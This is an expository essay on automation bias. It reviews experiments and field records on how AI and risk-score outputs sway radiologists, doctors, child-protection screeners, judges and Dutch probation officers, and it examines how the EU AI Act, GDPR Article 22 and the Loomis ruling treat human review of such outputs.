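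Few people adopted the AI's mistaken rating outright. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", which lay between the AI's rating and the witnesses' statements. As with the sepsis advice, counting only the people who agreed with the AI would have missed most of its harmful effect.

The last step may have made the result worse. People had to confirm or change the AI's rating, so some may have adjusted that rating instead of returning to their own. Showing them their first judgement and asking whether to keep it might have protected them better from the AI's influence.

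Experts in another study were much less willing to change their first judgements. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI flagged likely findings. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after entering provisional diagnoses.

Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who judged first. That gap is weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.07, one-tailed). But the AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%, and the rate of diagnoses jumped more than twice as far at that threshold among radiologists who saw the flags from the start as among those who judged first. The gap almost disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists checked those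 more carefully whatever the AI showed.

Those who judged first changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. By a rough calculation from the published counts, they had marked 61% of the flagged findings before seeing any flags. The flags therefore raised that figure by about 4 points when shown after the radiologists' own judgment, compared with about 10 points when shown before it. With so few radiologists, both estimates could be quite inaccurate. Experiments with laypeople are also inconclusive. Fogliato and colleagues report that Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a slight gain in accuracy from predicting first, while an earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference.

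### Reading the evidence first

Entering a judgement may matter less than having read the evidence behind it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products sold on Amazon, first from the product descriptions alone. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and rated each product again, once after the summary and once after the reviews. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were favourable.

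On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. In both orders, people recorded a rating before seeing the summary, so recording one cannot explain the difference.

Giving the summary less weight after reading the reviews was partly sensible, because it then offered less new information. But people also misjudged its influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in about 5%. A probation officer who records a judgement after only glancing at the first page may therefore get little protection from doing so.

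Judging first can even increase an AI's influence if people have to ask for its help. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske gave 130 people two puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. People without help got 33% of answers right. Those who could click for ChatGPT's help from the start got 49% right. Those who could click for it only after a first attempt got 38% right on that attempt and 67% right on their final answers.

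The people who had already made an attempt asked for help about twice as often. Someone who feels sure of "10 cents" sees no reason to ask, but trying to work out the answer may give her doubts. ChatGPT's answers were always right, so more influence meant more correct answers, and the experiment does not show what would happen with an AI that makes mistakes. It also reveals a weakness of providing output only on request, since the people who need the AI most may not ask for it.

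### Two opinions on one case

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an analysis of written cases by a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after answering questions about the cases. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% using only reference works and search engines, then 82% after seeing it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

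The doctors' answers influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering what the doctor had written. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore also has to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

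Breast screening already uses something like the fourth design, because two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently and a further step settles disagreements. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which four second readers saw the marks of a first reader, either an AI or a radiologist. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second readers found it in 20 of them. The second readers also dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms.

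They corrected errors more often when they knew who or what had made the marks (19% versus 14%). They were also more willing to overturn a wrong reading from the AI than an equally wrong one from a colleague. But no second reader worked without the marks, so the study cannot show how many of the 32 remaining cancers an independent reader would have found.

Other experiments suggest that a second reviewer who never sees the AI output can catch errors it would have led her to share, even if she makes more errors overall. When the AI was wrong about the meals, people working alone were right six times as often as people who saw its suggestion at once. Over all the meals, though, people working alone were right only 42% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The person who settles disagreements therefore has to work out whose error it was.

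### What a recorded first judgement adds

If an experiment has no group that never sees the AI's score, recording each reviewer's first judgement partly makes up for it, because she decides the same file once before seeing the score and once after. The record shows on which files she changed her mind, in which direction and how far, but it doesn't stop the score from influencing her, as the Deusto experiments showed. Rosbach and colleagues needed such records to calculate how much weight pathologists gave to an AI's estimates.

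If a reviewer changes their answer on a single file after seeing the AI's, that doesn't prove the AI caused the change, since people also notice new things on a second look. An organisation can estimate how often this happens by having reviewers look again at a random share of files without showing them any AI output. Suppose that, on files where the AI disagrees with them, reviewers switch to its answer 15% of the time when they see it, and 5% of the time on similar files when they look again without seeing it. The AI then accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points.

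Such records would have helped the Dutch justice ministry trace the effect of OxRec's faulty scores. If officers had saved a judgement before seeing each score, the ministry could have identified the files where they later moved towards the score and had other officers review them. An organisation that withdraws a score can also return to the saved judgement, so nobody has to decide as if the score had never appeared. It would need to add any legitimate information that arrived later and check whether the officer had sought that information because of the score.

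Saving a reviewer's judgement before they see the AI's score rules out the influence of that score, but a reviewer who has used the system for months may still be influenced by earlier scores. People in the tissue experiments repeated the AI's mistakes after it was turned off. Vicente and Matute also describe a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally picked up its criteria.

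### The costs of making reviewers wait

Delaying the AI output seems to add less time than one might expect. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists spent about three minutes on an X-ray whether they judged it before or after seeing the AI output, although those who judged first were much less likely to say that the AI had made them faster. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took about a minute longer on each case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Using a second reviewer takes far more time, because somebody has to read the whole file again. An organisation might reserve that design for a random sample of files, or for files where it would otherwise have to tell someone to disregard a score.

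Withholding the output can also reduce accuracy, because it weakens the AI's influence even when the AI is right. The published averages from the meal experiment suggest that the delaying designs lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the delay would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. The experiment could not reliably measure a loss as small as 5 points, so the true threshold could be quite different. But if an AI is wrong only one time in fifty, the delay could easily add more errors than it prevents.

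There is some evidence of this loss among doctors. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. An organisation may still accept the loss if it objects to a score because it considers the score unfair.

Another objection is that people become attached to their first answer. The veterinary radiologists seldom changed a diagnosis, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94% compared with 90%, judged against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists). Those figures imply that when a radiologist and the AI still disagreed at the end, the AI was right about two thirds of the time.

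The doctors changed their answers more readily than the radiologists. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Their AI commented on their answers and pointed out where it disagreed, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores. Reviewers may find it easier to reconsider when given a specific argument, although a persuasive argument from a faulty AI would also be harder to reject.

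Reviewers might also stop taking their first judgement seriously once they know that the AI's answer will follow. The short experiments show no sign of this. The doctors' first answers averaged 75%, close to the median of 74% in an earlier study that gave the same cases to doctors working without AI. In the puzzle experiment, people could skip the first attempt, but almost nobody did, and their first attempts were at least as good as the answers of people who expected no help. But these were paid volunteers working for an hour or less. An officer on her five-hundredth file, with more waiting, has much more reason to enter "medium" without much thought and then look at the software's answer.

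Reviewers who expect to see an AI output may start to treat their first judgement as a formality. An organisation can test for this by telling them, on a random selection of files, that no AI output will follow. If they judge those files more carefully or more accurately than the rest, they have started to do so, and their first judgements on the rest are a poor baseline for measuring the AI's influence and poor decisions to fall back on if the organisation withdraws the AI output.

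## Records of staff who worked with advisory algorithms

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and the participants had little to lose. Staff who use an algorithm at work may see its output every day for years, know their field well, and take the blame when something goes wrong. Their records could show whether any of this changes how they respond. But once an agency installs a tool, it usually shows a score on every file, so the records seldom include decisions made without one. The most informative records come from places where a software fault, a trial or a new rule made a comparison possible. The tools were also simpler than current AI systems, and most turned information about a person's past into a number without giving reasons.

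### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool for the staff who screen calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to send for investigation. The tool combined government records on the family into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, though a screener could still decline to send it for investigation if a supervisor approved.

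Some database queries returned zeros where they should have returned facts about the family, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with what screeners had seen. Most of the recalculated scores equalled the displayed ones or were close to them, but some were far apart.

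When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They evidently had information that the displayed score did not reflect. Investigators later accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that band.

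Comparing calls that should have had the same score but showed different ones tests the score's influence more directly. Among calls that should have carried the "mandatory" label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Hotline staff were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest band, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 57% of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. The hotline investigated about 45% of calls overall, but the wrongly labelled calls were probably riskier than average, so it is unclear how much the label raised the rate. This finding is less reassuring for a probation officer reviewing a falsely high score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also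 mention a study of mistaken sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but went along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The kind of error people correct more readily seems to vary by setting.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners could resist the wrong scores because they had heard the call and could open the same records the software had misread. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and staff hired later might do worse. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of its inputs might have shown screeners the zeros, or they might have decided the list made it unnecessary to open the records.

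The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people can ignore a recommendation when told to. The paper describes no warning about the fault and no order to ignore the scores, so screeners were free to weigh them as they saw fit. The errors also weren't random. Some scores didn't match because the records changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the abuser. If an investigation found facts that raised the recalculated score, a call could look "underestimated" because somebody had investigated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have had little effect on the scores, but any effect would make the screeners look better than they were.

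Before the tool arrived, screeners investigated 58% of the calls that it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of these calls, and the share was about the same whatever score appeared. So they apparently became more likely to investigate even calls that showed a misleadingly low score, which the score on the screen can't explain. Perhaps screeners had learned from earlier scores which family histories the tool rated as dangerous, much as people in the tissue experiments carried an AI's tendencies over to new images. Or something else may have changed at the hotline that nobody recorded.

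### A judge who saw half the recommendations

The court in Dane County, Wisconsin, took part in a randomised trial of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The tool uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the predictions into a recommendation. Researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half of them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The bottom three rows of the table come from its published counts.

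| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions matched 70% of the recommendations when the judge had not seen them. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points when the judge saw them, an increase too large to attribute to chance. So most of the agreement in the right-hand column did not come from deferring to the recommendations.

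The use of cash bail hardly changed overall, because it rose in cases where the tool recommended it and fell in cases where the tool did not. Comparing only the totals would not have shown this effect. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect, but some signs that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

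The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here, because nobody knows whether a person held to cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solved this by using the random assignment, which should give both groups the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to two fewer of these people per hundred cases in one group, the judge must have imposed needless bail on two more. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing either total, and it was close to zero. The judge had good reason to reject many of the recommendations. Following all of them would probably have been worse than leaving the judge to decide without the tool, mostly because it recommended cash bail too often.

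The trial may understate the tool's influence. Its data cover a single judge, who decided some cases with the tool's recommendation shown and others with it hidden (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). After seeing enough recommendations, a judge might guess what the tool would recommend from the criminal record alone. The cases with hidden recommendations would then not show how a judge decides without ever having seen the tool's recommendations, and its full influence would be larger than 5.6 points.

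### What an override rate can mean

Organisations often count how many outputs their staff reject. The Allegheny screeners rejected 34% of "mandatory" labels, and the Dane County judge rejected 24.5% of the recommendations shown. Neither rate measures how much the tool influenced decisions, though both look like evidence of independence.

In Dane County, the judge disagreed with 30.1% of the recommendations that were hidden and 24.5% of those that were shown, so showing the recommendation removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements (5.6 of 30.1 percentage points). Without the hidden recommendations for comparison, the 24.5% could have come from a judge who ignored the tool completely or from one who usually gave in to it.

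A very low override rate is ambiguous. Staff may reject only 2% of outputs because they would have reached the same answers themselves, because they assume the tool is more reliable than they are, or because they have no time to build a case against it. An organisation can test these explanations. Staff who really agree with the tool should reach the same answers when its output is hidden, and staff who are short of time should reject more outputs when they have longer to read.

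Staff may also follow a tool to protect themselves. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the tool recommended release. Kentucky's courts have used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and the state later added recommendations. The economist Alex Albright used this change to test two explanations of why judges follow algorithms. Judges already had the scores, so adding a recommendation should have changed nothing if they used the tool only to predict what a defendant would do. If a recommendation also reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, lenient bail should have become more common for lower-risk defendants. It did, and Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised the use of lenient bail by 50%.

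Judges might have other reasons to follow a recommendation, such as respect for official policy. But the result shows that people can follow a tool's recommendations more often without learning anything from them.

Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, so frequent overriding does not show careful thought either.

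### Judges who used scores less than reformers expected

Kentucky's judges often declined to follow the tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. Albright's 50% figure is consistent with this because it is a relative increase in one kind of bail decision, not a change in the share of people released.

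A separate Kentucky programme released low-level arrestees automatically and without bail, instead of leaving the decision to judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that it cut total hours in detention by 43%, while missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. The programme covered different people, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how much more a binding rule can change than advice can.

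Virginia judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than reducing risk. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The 2019 working paper reported that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so people do not always become dependent on a tool after long exposure to it.

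Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This is weak evidence that judges can disregard a score, because the score may not have much influence on them in the first place. It is calculated largely from the defendant's criminal record, so a judge who has already read the record learns little from it.

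### Influence without agreement

Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial, which followed 4,681 children, in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. For the others, the screen showed no score. A family kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

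The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. The share of children they investigated barely varied with the score, with or without the tool. Judged by any measure of agreement, the teams disregarded the tool.

Yet the children whose scores the teams could see went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also slightly lower, with stronger statistical evidence (p = 0.046), but the researchers had preregistered only its parts, not the index itself. The teams had investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Their notes suggest this was because the score summed up the family's history, so they spent more of the discussion on changes in the family and the caller's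 current worries.

Seeing the scores may also have changed how the teams treated Black children. Among children with below-median scores, the teams investigated Black children far more often than others when the score was hidden, and about as often when it was shown. Only 170 Black children were in the trial, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

If this county had later discovered a fault and counted the decisions that followed the score, it would have wrongly concluded that the score had almost no effect. Similarly, doctors in the sepsis experiment rejected the AI's plan but chose one close to it. In the transcripts that Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues studied in Douglas County, also in Colorado, caseworkers showed no objection to such tools in principle but explained away the scores they disagreed with. But Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial shows that a score can change which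 families a team worries about even when nobody tries to match it. Telling the team after the meeting to ignore the score would not have restored the discussion they would have had without it.

### Why staff seem to resist better than volunteers

Staff in these records followed algorithms less than many volunteers did. The Dane County judge yielded to the algorithm in less than a fifth of the cases where they disagreed, compared with about two-thirds for participants in the experiment on lethal force. The Allegheny screeners overruled many wrong scores.

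Part of the gap arises because experimenters often measure the cases where the AI is wrong, whereas the Dane County figure covers every case. The volunteers also had no experience of their task, while the screeners had done theirs without the tool and had information from other sources. An earlier experiment with pathologists fits this explanation, since the more experienced ones gave the AI less weight.

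The type of question may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns questions with an answer that somebody could check now, such as what is wrong with an aircraft or a patient. Research on the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, mostly concerns forecasts. Nobody can be certain whether a child will come to harm, so a screener may find it easier to believe that the software is wrong. If so, a reviewer could find it harder to disregard what an AI found in a scan than a probation officer finds it to disregard a risk score.

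### How the Dutch probation service withdrew its score

The service told its staff that OxRec was only an aid, but *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid report that exposed the faults, describes pressure to rely on it. Officers had to use a risk algorithm when preparing advice. The service sometimes encouraged them to adopt the result, and they were told in an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The service also did not explain the tool well enough for officers to tell when a score was less reliable. Being told to doubt their own judgement may have made the Dutch officers more deferential than the Allegheny screeners, who knew enough to doubt their scores, but the Inspectorate did not investigate how far the scores influenced the officers' advice.

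The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid described OxRec as a "mirror" that officers held up to their own judgement at the end of the process. This resembles the design in which a reviewer judges before seeing the output, but there is no baseline unless somebody records the first judgement.

The service was also slow to act. The Inspectorate told the service's directors about the first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec in February 2026. Officers then assessed the risk of reoffending without the score, with safeguards such as a second officer checking the advice. For new files, this is much safer than leaving a score on the screen and telling officers to ignore it.

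The service intended to bring OxRec back after repairing it. The pause gave it recent advice that officers had written without seeing a score, which it had lacked since 2018. If it restored the tool in a random selection of offices first, it could compare advice from those offices with advice from the others and measure the tool's influence on officers' advice, which the ministry could not reconstruct.

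## Rules that make AI output advisory, and what they require of the reviewer

The Dutch probation service told its officers that OxRec was only an aid. Many laws and court rulings rely on the same idea, that an agency may use an imperfect tool as long as a person makes the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

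How much such a rule can achieve depends on what it requires the reviewer to do with an output she has seen. Most of these rules let her weigh it freely. Some limit what she may use it for, and one well-known ruling comes close to requiring her to disregard it entirely.

### A power to disregard, not an order

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a category that covers many uses in areas such as criminal justice, education and asylum. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that overseers can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation.

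Article 14 lets the reviewer reject an output, which she would normally do after considering it and finding it wrong. This is free weighing, even though the article uses the word "disregard". Suppose a probation officer rejects a score of "high risk" and settles on "medium", but would have chosen "low" if she had never seen the score. She has used her power under Article 14, but the score has still influenced her. She could avoid this by deciding, before the score appears, not to use the system, but not if the software shows the score as soon as she opens the file.

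Remaining aware of automation bias demands little of reviewers, and the experiments suggest that it has modest effects. People can know about a bias without knowing how much it has affected their judgment. The warning in the tissue experiments helped considerably in one run and very little in another. Green cites a review which found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output.

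*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the duty falls on the provider, while much of the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not the workload or what managers tell their staff. For example, a warning on the screen could not have stopped the Dutch probation service from telling its officers to doubt their own judgement. A separate article requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include making overseers aware of automation bias, but the text does not state this.

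They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce the duty. No one can prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it, so courts would probably have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, for example by checking whether reviewers approved outputs within seconds. Providers may simply add a notice about the bias, or they may encourage reviewers to distrust the system too much, which would protect the provider but lead to overcorrection.

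Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Separate verification prevents the two people from influencing each other, but both know that the system found a match, and that match can mislead them both.

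Another part of the Act depends more heavily on people resisting influence. It exempts some systems in sensitive areas from the high-risk rules if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system can influence people even if nobody meant it to, and that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. The Deusto experiments support the objection, because people who had already recorded a judgement still moved towards a wrong AI rating.

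Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the Dutch service brings back a repaired OxRec before December 2027, it could have until 2030 to meet Article 14.

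The technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The unfinished ones could still do so, for instance through a provision for providers to let an organisation hide outputs on a random sample of files.

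### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. If the rule is taken literally, an organisation could avoid it by having an employee approve every output.

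In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could escape Article 22 of the GDPR, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions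 applies.

The judgment still lets reviewers weigh a score freely, but it limits how much weight the score may carry before the law treats it as the decision. The Court gave no figure for that limit, and it relied on a rate of agreement, which can mislead about the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90% of the same people without seeing the scores, the scores account for 5 percentage points of the refusal rate, but if staff would have refused 40%, the scores account for 55. The Dane County judge's decisions likewise matched most recommendations even when the judge could not see them.

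Judging reviewers' independence by how often they agree with the AI also gives organisations a bad incentive. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Staff could satisfy a regulator by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones. Hiding the output from reviewers on some files would give a regulator much better evidence of their independence.

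Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated if the AI output decisively shaped it, even if a trained reviewer knew about automation bias and had full power to reject the output.

People affected by a permitted automated decision can often ask for a human to intervene. The law does not require the reviewer to decide without seeing the automated result, so the reviewer may already know it. The review would be more independent if the organisation removed the result from the file first.

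### A score for some purposes only

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

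In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The court agreed with the limits stated in the report and added that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. It also required written warnings about the secrecy of the method, how far the tool has been validated, and concerns about bias, according to Midpage's case summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. When researchers tested similar warnings, people changed their estimates of risk but not their bail decisions.

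Under the ruling, a judge may use the score to choose treatment or conditions of supervision, but not to decide how long the sentence should be. This is a limiting instruction, the kind that failed most consistently in mock-jury experiments. Like the rule on earlier convictions, it forbids the use that comes most naturally. A judge who thinks that dangerous people should serve longer will find a prediction of reoffending relevant to the length of the sentence. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score will make it much less likely that someone gets the minimum sentence or avoids prison (Urban Milwaukee, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*).

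How much the ruling requires depends on what "determinative" means. It could mean that a score is never enough by itself to justify a decision. A judge can follow that rule by finding other reasons too, and the score may still tip a close case. It could also mean that the score must not change the outcome, so that the judge decides as she would have without it. That is the never-exposed standard, and judges often failed to meet it in experiments. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. That wording still doesn't settle whether the score may tip a close case.

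The trial judge later said that he had used the scores to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may have been right, since the crime and the record could have been enough to justify it. But he had seen the scores before he weighed the other factors, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. A second judge sentencing from the same file without the scores could have given better evidence of whether they affected the sentence.

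Green finds a contradiction in the ruling. The court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, but defended Loomis's sentence by saying that the score had not changed it. If a score never changes a decision, there is no reason to show it to a judge. This is a good objection to the stricter reading, but it works less well against the looser one, under which a score may change some decisions as one factor among several. On the looser reading, though, the court could not assume that the score had made no difference to Loomis.

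### Does a flawed reviewer make a flawed tool acceptable?

Green argues more broadly that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. If people are poor at spotting a tool's mistakes, requiring a reviewer makes the tool easier to defend without making it safe, so an agency may adopt software that it would otherwise have had to improve or reject. The rule also moves the blame from the managers who chose the tool to the employee who used it.

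His example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it merely a "second opinion" when people objected.

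A defender of human oversight can reply that a reviewer can be useful even when the AI influences them. The Allegheny screeners overruled many scores that were far too low, and the people who checked AI-extracted emissions figures caught most of the mistyped ones. Without a reviewer, these errors would have gone through. An organisation may also want the AI to influence its reviewers. The pathologists' estimates became more accurate on average when they saw the AI's estimates, and a rule that made them ignore those estimates would have prevented that improvement.

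The two sides are partly making different comparisons. The defender compares a tool with a reviewer to the same tool without one. Green's argument requires comparing the reviewed tool to the decisions people would make if the agency had never adopted it. Both sides have a point in Dane County. The judge's freedom to reject recommendations probably protected defendants from needless cash bail, but the trial gives no reason to think the tool itself helped them.

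The defender's argument is also weaker for errors that look plausible in each file. A reviewer may notice an absurd score, but she is unlikely to notice that a tool rates a whole group slightly too high, because she sees one person at a time. It took an inspection to establish that OxRec's formulas had been swapped.

Green proposes that before using a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. He does not want to replace reviewers with automatic decisions, and he accepts that better designs might help, including asking people to decide before they see the output. The defender could also accept Green's proposal, since a reviewer who catches errors would meet its requirement that oversight works.

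### Redeciding 1,000 cases

Suppose a city uses a scoring tool to help staff decide applications for rent support, and then learns that the tool used nationality, which the law forbids. The tool had recommended refusing 1,000 applications, and the staff, who could weigh the recommendation freely, refused 500 of them. The city must now decide all 1,000 again. Assume that staff who had never seen a score would have refused 300, so the tool caused 200 of the refusals.

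The city could give the files back to the same staff and tell them to ignore the scores, much as American courts rely on jurors to obey a judge. Nobody has measured how much the scores would still influence the staff. In the mock-jury experiments by Wilson and by Engel, a plain instruction to ignore information left about 25% to 70% of its effect on verdicts. The table applies those shares, and a middle value of 50%, to the city's files.

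| How the city redecides | Refusals | Refusals due to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 500 | 200 |
| Same staff, 25% of the influence remains | 350 | 50 |
| Same staff, 50% remains | 400 | 100 |
| Same staff, 70% remains | 440 | 140 |
| New staff, scores removed | 300 | 0 |

The same staff could do worse in practice than the table suggests. Jurors heard the instruction before they gave a verdict, whereas these employees have already made and signed their decisions. They may also believe the scores were accurate and see little reason to ignore them. Explaining why it is unfair to use nationality might make them more willing to ignore the scores, but it would not undo the scores' influence on how they read the files. Some might overcorrect and approve applications they would have refused without the tool.

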